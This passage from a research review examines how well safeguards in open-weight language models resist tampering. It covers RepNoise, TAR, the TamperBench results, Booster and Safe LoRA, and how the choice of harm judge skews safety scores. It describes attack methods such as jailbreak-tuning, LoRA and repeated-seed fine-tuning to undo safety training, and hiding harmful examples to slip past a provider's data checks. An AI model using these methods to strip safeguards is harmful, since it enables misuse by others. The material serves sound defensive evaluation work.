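where $C$ is general capability and $\delta$ is the largest loss of capability the attacker will accept. A bigger budget only adds attacks to the set, so $HS^*$ can rise with $B$ but never fall. An experiment tries a few attacks from the set, so it gives a lower limit on what the attacker could achieve. An honest developer isn't trying to maximise harm and usually trains with ordinary settings, so the average over ordinary runs is a better guide to the risk of accidents.

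In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish worst-case security from average-case safety. They compare claims about defences to the ratings of household safes. One such rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it is impossible to open.

### Repeating published attacks

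Qi, Wei and colleagues tested RepNoise and TAR, two methods for hardening a model before release. They chose these two because the developers had stated clearly which attacks the defences should withstand. Their tests mostly used those attacks. They also used the hardened models that the developers had published, so mistakes in reimplementing the defences can't explain the results.

The original test of RepNoise had no randomness because the code presented the training examples in the same order every time and the model always chose its most probable next token. Qi's group used the same data, settings and code, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published result was within the range they found. But at the two highest of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

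The results for TAR were similar. Its inventors had reported that two of three attacks restored none of the model's hazardous biology knowledge and that the third restored some, reaching about 45% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 25%. But over five repeats, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before hardening.

An attacker can keep the best run and throw the others away. If each run succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is

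$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.3$ and $k = 5$ this is 83%. A defence that stops 70% of individual runs would therefore stop only 17% of attackers who try five times.

Qi's group then replaced the inventors' training code with a widely used standard program. The attack on RepNoise worked consistently with this program, and the model defended with RepNoise was as vulnerable as the undefended one. Attacks on TAR also generally became more reliable, and a small change to the learning rate schedule made them more reliable still.

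The attacks that TAR had resisted began with extremely large gradients, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates broke the model. Training that began with smaller updates avoided this. If they are right, much of TAR's resistance came from unstable training, which an attacker can fix, and the model still had the hazardous knowledge.

Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content gave more direct evidence that defended models keep harmful knowledge. A hundred harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in a model defended with RepNoise. In a model defended with TAR, fine-tuning on text about subjects the defence was meant to leave intact largely restored the biology knowledge it was meant to remove. The data didn't contain this knowledge, so the model must have kept it in some form. With an early version of TAR, changing the format of the test questions was enough to reveal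 some of it.

Averaging over attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. The version of the TAR paper that Qi's group examined averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings. Both groups found that LoRA fine-tuning gets past TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks used LoRA. If, hypothetically, 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%. That looks safe, but an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

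### Searching over attack settings

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) made this kind of search systematic in *TamperBench*. They tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Two of the attacks fine-tune on harmless text, to represent accidental damage to a model's safety. Three fine-tune on openly harmful data, which in one case is in French. Another three, known as jailbreak-tuning, add jailbreak wording to the harmful examples. The last attack manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

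Each fine-tuning attack was tried 40 times on each model, with different learning rates, training lengths and other settings. The most harmful model was then selected from those whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro had fallen by no more than 10%. A judge called StrongREJECT scored answers to harmful prompts from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

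The limit on capability loss makes the test more realistic. Without it, the search sometimes chose a model that complied with everything but was too damaged to be useful. One hardened model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 40% to zero. The limit is somewhat noisy, however, because it relies on accuracy over 140 questions, which has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. In the first version of the paper, the worst-case score was above 0.68 for all 21 models and above 0.77 for all those with more than a billion parameters. These included five hardened copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all published by the inventors of the defences. The unhardened model averaged 0.77 over the malicious attacks, with a worst case of 0.88. Triplet, which trains the model to give all harmful prompts similar internal representations, lowered the average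 by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.21, but the model hardened with it had lost much of its general capability before any attack.

Because of such results, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet a leading defence. They later made several attacks stronger. Harmful examples rose from 2% of the jailbreak-tuning data to all of it, and ordinary harmful fine-tuning used 1,350 examples instead of 64. In a comparison from the later version, Triplet's method averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. A different judge or a different copy of the defence may account for some of the change. Even so, an attacker who tries several methods would gain almost as much from the defended model as from the undefended one.

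The later version also adds the researchers' own implementations of seven hardening methods. Booster, SDD and TAR are among them, and CRL is the method behind Triplet. T-Vaccine applies Vaccine's disturbances only to selected layers. CTRL rewrites training answers so that the model finds them more predictable. RSN-Tune retrains only those neurons that respond to harmful prompts and that ordinary tasks don't need. The researchers first checked whether each implementation worked, often by repeating a test from the original paper:

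| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness of 0.03, compared with 0.18 undefended |
| CTRL | Fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness of 0.37, compared with 0.58 undefended |
| TAR | Five attacks from its own paper, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average harmfulness of 0.717, compared with 0.760 undefended |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B, 10% harmful data | 7% of answers harmful, compared with 15% in its own paper |
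| SDD | Fine-tuning on 10, 50 or 100 examples | Resisted 10; general capability fell with 50 and 100 |
| CRL | Jailbreak prompts, no fine-tuning | 5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 15% undefended |
| RSN-Tune | Harmless fine-tuning | No clear benefit, even with the inventors' code |

Most of the methods therefore did something useful in a fairly easy test, although SDD needed a learning rate forty times the published one.

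Hossain's group then gave two of the defences the same advantage as the attacker, running 30 trials over the settings of Booster and of a simplified TAR to find those that best resisted a weakened attack. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned Booster lowered the harmfulness score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the strong attack, its score was at least 0.82. Qwen3-8B with no defence had reached 0.87 in the first version's tests.

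A paper that tested Booster only against the weakened attack could truthfully report that the defence removes seven-eighths of the harm. Against the strong attack, Booster appears nearly useless. Its effect on general capability before the attack is the same in both cases, because the developer releases the same weights. The two tests therefore lead to completely different conclusions about whether that effect is worth accepting.

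No single ranking of attacks by strength holds for every model and defence. LoRA changes far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but in 14 of the 21 models it did at least as much harm for a similar or smaller loss of capability, and it is the attack that gets past TAR. Booster and Vaccine, by contrast, were designed mainly with LoRA in mind and do badly against full fine-tuning. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* combined three sets of attack data with three sets of test prompts. Vaccine had a higher harmful score than ordinary alignment in eight of the nine combinations, and Booster in six.

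### Training for longer

An attacker may not need to search for a different attack. Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack for longer. They borrowed the idea from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), where a standard check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often.

The experiment tested six defences on four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The defences were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which trains a model to forget harmful answers so that the forgetting should survive small changes to the weights. Each model, with each defence and without any, was then fine-tuned on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, with no harmless data, for three passes (3,375 updates). Using three learning rates gave 72 runs with a defence and 12 without.

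They measured harmfulness at 21 points in each run, using StrongREJECT on 1,000 prompts that were not in the training data. They measured general capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in total.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model.

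A defended model could become more harmful after release and still be much safer than an undefended one, so comparing the two is a better test of a defence than checking whether harmfulness has increased since release. The defences made practically no difference on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model with 0.528.

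Results on the other models varied more. These are four runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General capability: release / end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 / 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 / 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 / 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 / 0.378 |

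With Vaccine on Llama-2, the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to make the model collapse under harmful training, but Zephyr lost only about seven points of capability while becoming very harmful. Qwen3 with VAA came closer to collapse, with an accuracy of 0.255, which is about what guessing gives on questions with four options. If that model was still useful when its harmfulness peaked, an attacker could have stopped training at that point.

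VAA on Zephyr is the one clear success, with harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But the defence had already lowered Zephyr's general capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack. This supports the view that strong protection reduces capability, though it is only one combination of method and model. VAA also reduced capability on Qwen3, where it limited harmfulness much less effectively.

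The experiment has some of the weaknesses that Qi's group had criticised. Each run used one random seed, and the attacks all used one dataset. More seeds could only have strengthened the attacker's best result, so the defences that failed would still have failed, but VAA's success on Zephyr is less certain. A longer attack might also have overcome VAA. Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt SAM-unlearning from a different purpose, so its failure is weaker evidence against the original method.

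### Changing the harmful data

All of these searches and longer attacks tested hardening. Hossain and colleagues concentrated on it in *TamperBench* because it is the kind of defence that still applies to public weights. As a result, researchers have not tested mixing in safety data or repairing the finished model with the same kind of search. They have mostly strengthened attacks on these two defences by raising the share of harmful data.

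Three of the *TamperBench* researchers, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, had done this earlier in *SafeTuneBed* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven tasks, from sorting news articles to following general instructions, with harmful examples making up 0%, 5% or 30% of the training data. They compared ordinary LoRA training with Vaccine and with Lisa, which alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data.

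When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, Lisa did worse than ordinary training and Vaccine. On a standard set of harmful requests, between 12% and 25% of answers lacked a refusal phrase after ordinary training or with Vaccine, depending on the task, compared with up to 39% with Lisa. When 30% of the data was harmful, Lisa had the lowest rate. The rate reached more than 62% after ordinary training, 58% with Vaccine and 49% with Lisa. On Alpaca with the same share of harmful data, GPT-4o-mini graded the harmfulness of answers at 3.53 out of 5 after ordinary training, 3.28 with Vaccine and 2.01 with Lisa.

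Lisa would therefore have left an honest customer worse off but helped a provider facing a malicious one. One possible reason is that Meta had already trained this model thoroughly to refuse, and Lisa's safety data partly replaced those refusals with less cautious answers. A test at only one share of harmful data could have suggested either that Lisa helps or that it does harm, depending on the share chosen.

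General capability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 46% for both ordinary training and Lisa at every harmful share, and MT-Bench scores stayed around 6.8 to 7.0 out of 10. These tests don't show whether Lisa slowed learning of the customer's task. In its inventors' experiments, Lisa had lost accuracy when that task was mathematics.

*Beyond Average Safety* covers both training-time defences and repair, with harmful shares from 5% to 50%. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen 3.5 models, with three random seeds and 20 passes through 1,000 examples from SST2, AGNews or GSM8K. With Safe LoRA and AsFT, harmfulness barely changed as the harmful share rose, but accuracy on GSM8K was only about 15% because the models had stayed safe by not learning the task. Kim's group found much the same when they tested AsFT.

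The paper's own method reacts to the strength of the attack. Let $g$ be an estimate of how many safety examples have become clearly less probable than they were in the aligned model, minus the fraction the provider tolerates. In the main experiments that fraction was 5%. Each update moves the parameters in the direction

$$d = -\nabla L_{\text{task}} - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L_{\text{task}}}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right),$$

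where $\kappa$ controls how early the correction begins. If the customer's data does not threaten safety, $\lambda$ is zero and training proceeds as usual. The harder the harmful examples push $g$ upwards, the larger the correction becomes. A penalty with a fixed weight cannot adjust like this, so it may be too strong for an honest customer and too weak for a malicious one. The method consistently beat its rivals in the paper's tests, but those rivals used settings from their original papers wherever possible, and nobody searched for an attack designed to defeat the new method.

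Other inventors have tested even higher shares of harmful data, such as 60% for AsFT and 90% for SLDR. But these experiments hold the training settings fixed, and the share of harmful data is only a rough measure of an attack's strength. In the first version of *TamperBench*, jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack, although 98% of its data was harmless.

The source of the harmful data can matter as much. PATCHER, whose simulated attacks used BeaverTails, lowered the harmful score on one set of prompts by 68% when the real attack also used BeaverTails, but by only 47% and 6% when it used two other harmful datasets.

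### Which attacks to prepare for

Defenders can fairly argue that many real threats are weak. A customer of a fine-tuning service can't replace the training program, and an honest developer won't run 40 trials to find the most damaging settings. Qi's group accept this and say that protection against milder threats, such as fine-tuning on harmless data, would still be progress, provided researchers say which threat they mean.

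This reply works best for accidents. *TamperBench* probably overstates the risk from harmless fine-tuning, because the researchers picked the most harmful acceptable result from each search for those attacks too. In the first version, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.34 over the two harmless attacks, and the Llama-3-8B models averaged between 0.41 and 0.62. These averages reflect bad luck or bad settings more than a typical project. An average over ordinary settings would be more useful to an honest developer, and a defence that failed the full search might do well on it.

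A developer shouldn't assume that a hardened model will stay safe even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. A hundred harmless examples removed RepNoise's protection, although neither set of examples tested was typical. One set gave the model a new, more obedient persona, and the other consisted of Alpaca examples that researchers had selected as especially damaging.

A malicious customer of a fine-tuning service is less limited than the attacker in the usual experiment. The customer can submit the same job several times and keep the best model, so Qi's results on random seeds also apply to services. Some providers let customers change the learning rate and the number of passes. Jailbreak-tuning with 2% harmful data began as a way to get past a provider's data checks. But the provider can see repeated jobs, charge for each one and test the finished model before releasing it.

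The reply is weak for open-weight models. Hardening that stops only unskilled attackers no longer protects against them once a skilled attacker removes the safeguards and publishes the modified model, which anyone can then download. It may still delay misuse of a new model, or deter people from attacking models that few others care about.

To decide whether a defence is worth its cost, a developer would ideally weight its benefit by how often each kind of attack occurs:

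$$\overline{\Delta HS} = \sum_b P(b)\, \Delta HS(b),$$

where $P(b)$ is the share of fine-tuning runs with attack budget $b$, including harmless runs. For a service with mostly honest customers, the terms for weak attacks and accidents dominate, and Lisa's poor result on harmless data would count heavily against it. For an open-weight model, the sum understates the danger, because a single strong attack can affect many users. None of these studies estimates $P(b)$.

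The small losses in task performance reported for mixing and repair therefore remain largely untested against a determined customer. A suitable test would let the attacker search over the data and the few settings that a real service exposes, while the provider controls everything else. It would also measure accuracy on the customer's task at each proportion of harmful data, since Safe LoRA and AsFT looked robust on GSM8K only when the model's accuracy in mathematics was ignored.

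## The effect of how harmlessness is judged

A harmful score depends on the judge as well as on the model. The tests of BackdoorAlign, WSR-Tune and the safety basin used keyword rules, the Safe LoRA experiments used GPT-4 as a grader, and Hossain and colleagues used StrongREJECT. These judges use different criteria, so the same answer can get different verdicts, and sometimes the choice of judge changes whether a defence appears to work.

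### What each judge counts as harm

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Any answer without one of these phrases counts as harmful. This method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it only checks how the model words its answer.

Moderation classifiers assess the content of a text. OpenAI's moderation API gives a text a score from 0 to 1 for each category in the company's policy. Llama Guard 3 is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the model's 13 hazard categories, which include violent crimes, weapons, defamation, elections and specialised advice.

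Other classifiers cover different harms. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) combines Llama Guard 3 with two of them, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard. ShieldGemma covers dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, while WildGuard also covers privacy and misinformation. The benchmark counts an answer as unsafe when at least two of the three classifiers do. There is no standard definition of harm. *Llama Guard* (2023) explains that the developer of such a classifier has to choose a list of risks and decide what counts as harmful within each one.

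A compliance judge classifies answers by whether they give users what they asked for. SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, comes with such a judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 2,640 answers that people had labelled.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, set out to measure how useful an answer would be to someone who wanted to do harm. Their judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing each answer is. With $r = 1$ for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and with the two ratings rescaled to $s$ and $c$ between 0 and 1, the score is

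$$(1 - r)\,\frac{s + c}{2}.$$

A compliant answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores $(0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5$. Incoherent text should score 0, the same as a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared several judges' ratings with human ratings on 1,361 answers, most of them to jailbreak prompts. They treated the median rating from five labellers as correct. The table shows how far each judge was from that rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive average difference means the judge overstated harm.

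| Judge | Average difference | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 grader from the 2023 fine-tuning study | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| OpenAI moderation interface | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT, language model with rubric | +0.01 | 0.08 |
| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned model | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The refusal-phrase rule even tended to rank the jailbreaks in the opposite order from people. Jailbreaks are probably an unusually hard test for the rule, because they often make a model comply with vague or useless text. A model fine-tuned on harmful answers usually complies more fluently, so the rule may overstate its harm less. The moderation interface instead missed most of the harm. A dangerous answer can be worded too neutrally for such a filter to detect.

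StrongREJECT also did well in a newer comparison by someone who hadn't designed it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same underlying language model for the five judges that needed one. One of the judges, JADES, splits a harmful request into parts and grades each one. On the first set, JADES matched the human labels on 92.3% of answers, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier.

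The second set contained no refusals, and people had labelled only 73 of its 330 answers as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but a judge that labelled every answer a failure would have been right 78% of the time. More than a third of the answers that the JailbreakBench judge labelled successful were not.

### How judging errors change a comparison

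Suppose a share $h$ of a model's answers is truly harmful. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe answers and misses a share $m$ of harmful ones, the measured share is

$$h_{\text{measured}} = f + (1 - f - m)\,h.$$

A true change of $\Delta h$ therefore appears as $(1 - f - m)\,\Delta h$. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports both error rates for Llama Guard 3 on several sets of labelled answers. On BeaverTails, it flagged 4.0% of the safe answers and missed 46.0% of the harmful ones. On HarmBench, it flagged 35.3% of the safe answers and missed 3.7% of the harmful ones. Some of these apparent errors may reflect different definitions of harm, since each dataset has its own labels.

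If a defence lowered the true rate of harmful answers from 60% to 10%, Llama Guard 3 would measure a fall from 34% to 9% with the BeaverTails error rates, and from 72% to 41% with the HarmBench ones. Both measurements would show an improvement but understate it. With the HarmBench error rates, a reader might also conclude that the defended model was still very unsafe.

Large effects can remain when the judge changes. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared its main judge with three others, which agreed with it on 85% to 91% of 467 answers. The measured compliance rate of the paper's safeguard was between 1.96% and 2.82% with all four judges.

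Smaller effects can disappear when the judge changes. CRL, the method behind Triplet, did slightly better than no defence when responses were scored with the small fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT. When Hossain and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and the full rubric instead, the defended and undefended models both averaged 0.85.

High agreement between judges can also be misleading if most answers are safe. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two language-model judges agreed on 95.2% of their labels for unsafe compliance. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

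$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. The researchers also tried a keyword rule, but it labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

Some answers are harder to judge than others. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that two judges gave very similar measurements of over-refusal but substantially different measurements of harmful compliance. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. So a defence tested mainly on violent requests may have a more trustworthy score than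 one tested on bad financial advice.

### Refusing and answering safely

The formula above assumes that a defence leaves the judge's error rates unchanged. This may be false if the defence or the fine-tuning changes the kind of answer a model gives.

A model can answer a harmful question safely without refusing, for instance by explaining the danger or suggesting where to get help. It can also refuse and then help anyway. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a user asking Llama-3.1-8B how to destroy evidence of a murder. The model said it couldn't help, then offered cleaning tips. A check for refusal phrases would classify this answer as safe, but Llama Guard 3 marked it unsafe.

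Answers that comply also vary in how harmful they are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use against a relative. One produced a list of abuse and the other a bland remark about the economy. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as compliance. Google's Perspective API, which estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic, scored the list 0.90 and the remark 0.04.

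The two kinds of measure can move in opposite directions. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on harmless instructions through OpenAI's interface, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original model. They suspect OpenAI had added safeguards, since the training log showed a safety evaluation. But some of the remaining answers included threats and sexual insults, which the original model had not produced.

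### Models that answer with one letter

Experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues show that a judge can go badly wrong when fine-tuning changes the form of a model's answers. They fine-tuned four models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) on five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four had checkable answers: GSM8K, Science10k (science questions with reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ.

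They tried four LoRA settings, using a rank of 16 or 64 on either all the linear layers or only two matrices in each attention layer. There were 80 training runs of five passes each. After every pass, they tested the model on 1,840 harmful prompts: 440 from SORRY-Bench, 1,200 from two BeaverTails sets and 200 from XSTest. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge harmfulness and the SORRY-Bench judge to measure compliance. They also measured the perplexity of the answers under GPT-2, an older language model, as a rough check on coherence.

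Safety generally fell in the first two training passes and then recovered, while accuracy on the task kept rising. By the end, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as before fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, which had a harmful score of 27.0 before fine-tuning, became safer. Only the smallest model became less safe on average. A study that trained for one pass could therefore report a loss of safety that would have mostly disappeared after five.

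The harmful scores of the Qwen models fluctuated widely on ARC and BoolQ. ARC trains a model to output a single letter and BoolQ a single word, and the models began to answer harmful prompts in the same way. Llama Guard 3 marked many of these answers unsafe. For example, a Llama model fine-tuned on BoolQ replied only "FALSE" when asked for help hiding a murder, and Llama Guard 3 marked the reply unsafe. The average harmful score rose as perplexity rose.

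The researchers consider "safe" the better label for such answers, since a stray letter gives no help with a crime. A refusal-phrase rule would wrongly label them unsafe, as Llama Guard 3 does, while StrongREJECT is designed to score them near 0. But a low score wouldn't prove that the model is still safe, because it might comply with a harmful request written as a multiple-choice question, and ordinary safety prompts wouldn't reveal this. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside the harmful score and rewriting safety prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task.

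The problem could affect many tests of defences, because fine-tuning on SST2 or AGNews also trains a model to output short labels. A defence that stopped the model from answering everything with a label could appear to restore its refusals, when part of the improvement was only that the model could write sentences again.

### Different judges and prompts

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared their two judges on models fine-tuned on Alpaca, where incoherence was less of a problem. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates. They conclude that the models gave some safe answers that weren't refusals. Another possible reason is that Llama Guard 3 missed some harmful answers, as it often did on BeaverTails. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes, while compliance rose overall.

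The choice of prompts also affected whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model safer or less safe. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, its harmful score was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on a set of clearly malicious BeaverTails prompts. Both tests used the same model and judge.

Hossain and colleagues measured how closely four safety benchmarks agree. For 48 combinations of a model and an attack, they compared how much each benchmark's score changed after the attack. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that these changes fall in the same order on two benchmarks, and 0 would mean that the two orders are unrelated.

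| Benchmark compared with StrongREJECT | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.71 |
| SafetyGap (help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks) | 0.66 |
| Policy-Eval (violations of usage policies) | 0.54 |

The benchmarks rank attacks by damage in mostly the same order, but their results are not close enough for one benchmark to replace another. The rankings might differ more for several defences against the same attack, because the differences between defences would usually be smaller.

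A defence can also improve one kind of safety while weakening another. Qi and colleagues tested TAR-Bio-v1, the first public version of a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model that TAR's developers had hardened to remove hazardous biology knowledge. It complied with 58.3% of harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, while the original model complied with 22.2%.

Even measured hazardous knowledge depended on the prompt format. The standard WMDP test gives the model a bare question and checks which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability as the next token. On this test, TAR-Bio-v1 scored about 25%, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions in Llama-3's usual chat format. The model answered in free text, so they had GPT-4o and human labellers identify the option it chose. Accuracy rose above 45%, which means the model had kept much more of the knowledge than the standard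 test showed.

TAR's developers later released a corrected version, TAR-Bio-v2, after removing a lot of biology text they had found in the data meant to preserve harmless abilities. Using the chat format no longer sharply raised the new model's accuracy, but the model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless biology questions.

### LoRA compared with Safe LoRA

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA, the repair that projects fine-tuning updates onto the alignment direction. For ordinary LoRA, they chose the most accurate model across all settings and passes. For Safe LoRA, they reported both the most accurate model and the one with the lowest harmful score. The table shows eight of their 16 combinations of model and task.

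| Task and model | Accuracy: LoRA / Safe LoRA, most accurate / Safe LoRA, safest | Harmful score: same order |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B | 35.8 / 32.7 / 31.1 | 11.2 / 7.2 / 5.7 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 / 67.8 / 49.7 | 6.9 / 3.2 / 2.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 72.8 / 79.1 / 78.1 | 8.5 / 6.9 / 6.6 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 76.8 / 81.6 / 71.0 | 7.0 / 5.9 / 5.1 |
| Science10k, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1 / 69.9 / 67.7 | 3.6 / 6.7 / 3.3 |
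| Science10k, Qwen3-8B | 77.7 / 75.9 / 67.8 | 5.7 / 9.7 / 6.6 |
| ARC, Qwen3-4B | 86.9 / 85.9 / 84.8 | 48.7 / 5.8 / 4.5 |
| ARC, Qwen3-8B | 91.0 / 91.8 / 91.5 | 35.8 / 18.6 / 18.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the most accurate models of each kind, since that applies the same selection rule to both. Safe LoRA had a lower harmful score in 11 of the 16 combinations, though one of these differences was negligible. It also had lower accuracy in 11. In five combinations, including mathematics on both Qwen models, it had a lower harmful score with no loss of accuracy. These results don't support a general claim that improving safety always reduces accuracy or that it never does.

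The largest apparent success is also the least reliable. On ARC, Safe LoRA lowered Qwen3-4B's harmful score by 43 points and its accuracy by only one point. But Llama Guard 3 had marked many one-letter answers unsafe, and Safe LoRA made the answers more coherent, so much of the drop in the harmful score probably doesn't reflect a reduction in actual harm.

The choice of model to report can also exaggerate the trade-off. On GSM8K, the safest Llama-3.1-8B model was 18 points less accurate than the most accurate Safe LoRA model. It gave about a dozen fewer harmful answers out of 1,840, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

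### Variation between runs

Fraser and colleagues examined how much harmfulness scores vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on Alpaca, five times each with different random seeds, and tested the models on SORRY-Bench. They generated answers at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks others.

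At a temperature of 0.7, repeated tests of the same model gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. One fine-tuned model refused to insult a group of students in one run and wrote a racist answer to the same prompt in another. The higher temperature raised the average harmful score of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Training with different seeds added more variation. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B had a compliance rate of 73% or 82% after four passes through the Dolly dataset, depending on the seed.

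Some papers still use much smaller tests. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster into one hardening method. They attacked the hardened Llama-2-7B with 500 harmful examples and tested it on ten prompts. When they trained and tested one configuration twice without fixing the random seed, its summary score, which they call resilience, was 72 in one run and 81 in the other. Booster alone scored 82, so the combined method looked clearly worse in the first case and about equal in the second.

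Resilience combines the keyword-based harm scores before and after the attack, $H_{\text{pre}}$ and $H_{\text{post}}$, with the percentage of refusals afterwards, $R$. For these runs it was

$$\left(50 - \frac{H_{\text{post}}}{2}\right) + \left(25 - \frac{H_{\text{post}} - H_{\text{pre}}}{2}\right) + \frac{R}{4}.$$

$H_{\text{post}}$ was 20 both times. $H_{\text{pre}}$ rose from 24 to 32, which added four points, and refusals rose from 20% to 40%, which added five. With ten prompts, the rise in refusals amounts to two answers.

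Akram and colleagues acknowledge another flaw in the keyword score. It counts words such as "harmful", "illegal" and "address", so a polite refusal containing all three words scores 30, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words scores zero. After the attack, the combined method's refusal rate fell from 100% to 20%, yet its keyword harm score improved from 24 to 20. The researchers therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's moderation score and don't use resilience to rank methods.

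A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from the number of prompts alone. If a judge marks a share $p$ of $n$ answers as harmful, the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The table compares ten prompts with 700, the size of the BeaverTails evaluation set.

| Observed rate | Interval with 10 prompts | Interval with 700 prompts |
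|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0.5% |
| 20% | 6% to 51% | 17% to 23% |
| 50% | 24% to 76% | 46% to 54% |

A model that gave no harmful answers to ten prompts could still have a true harmful-answer rate above 25%. The difference between Booster's 50% refusal rate and the combined method's 20% is not statistically significant. Akram and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about forty prompts per method, and that distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred.

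These intervals leave out judging errors and variation between training runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and a researcher averages $k$ of them on the same prompts, the standard error is roughly

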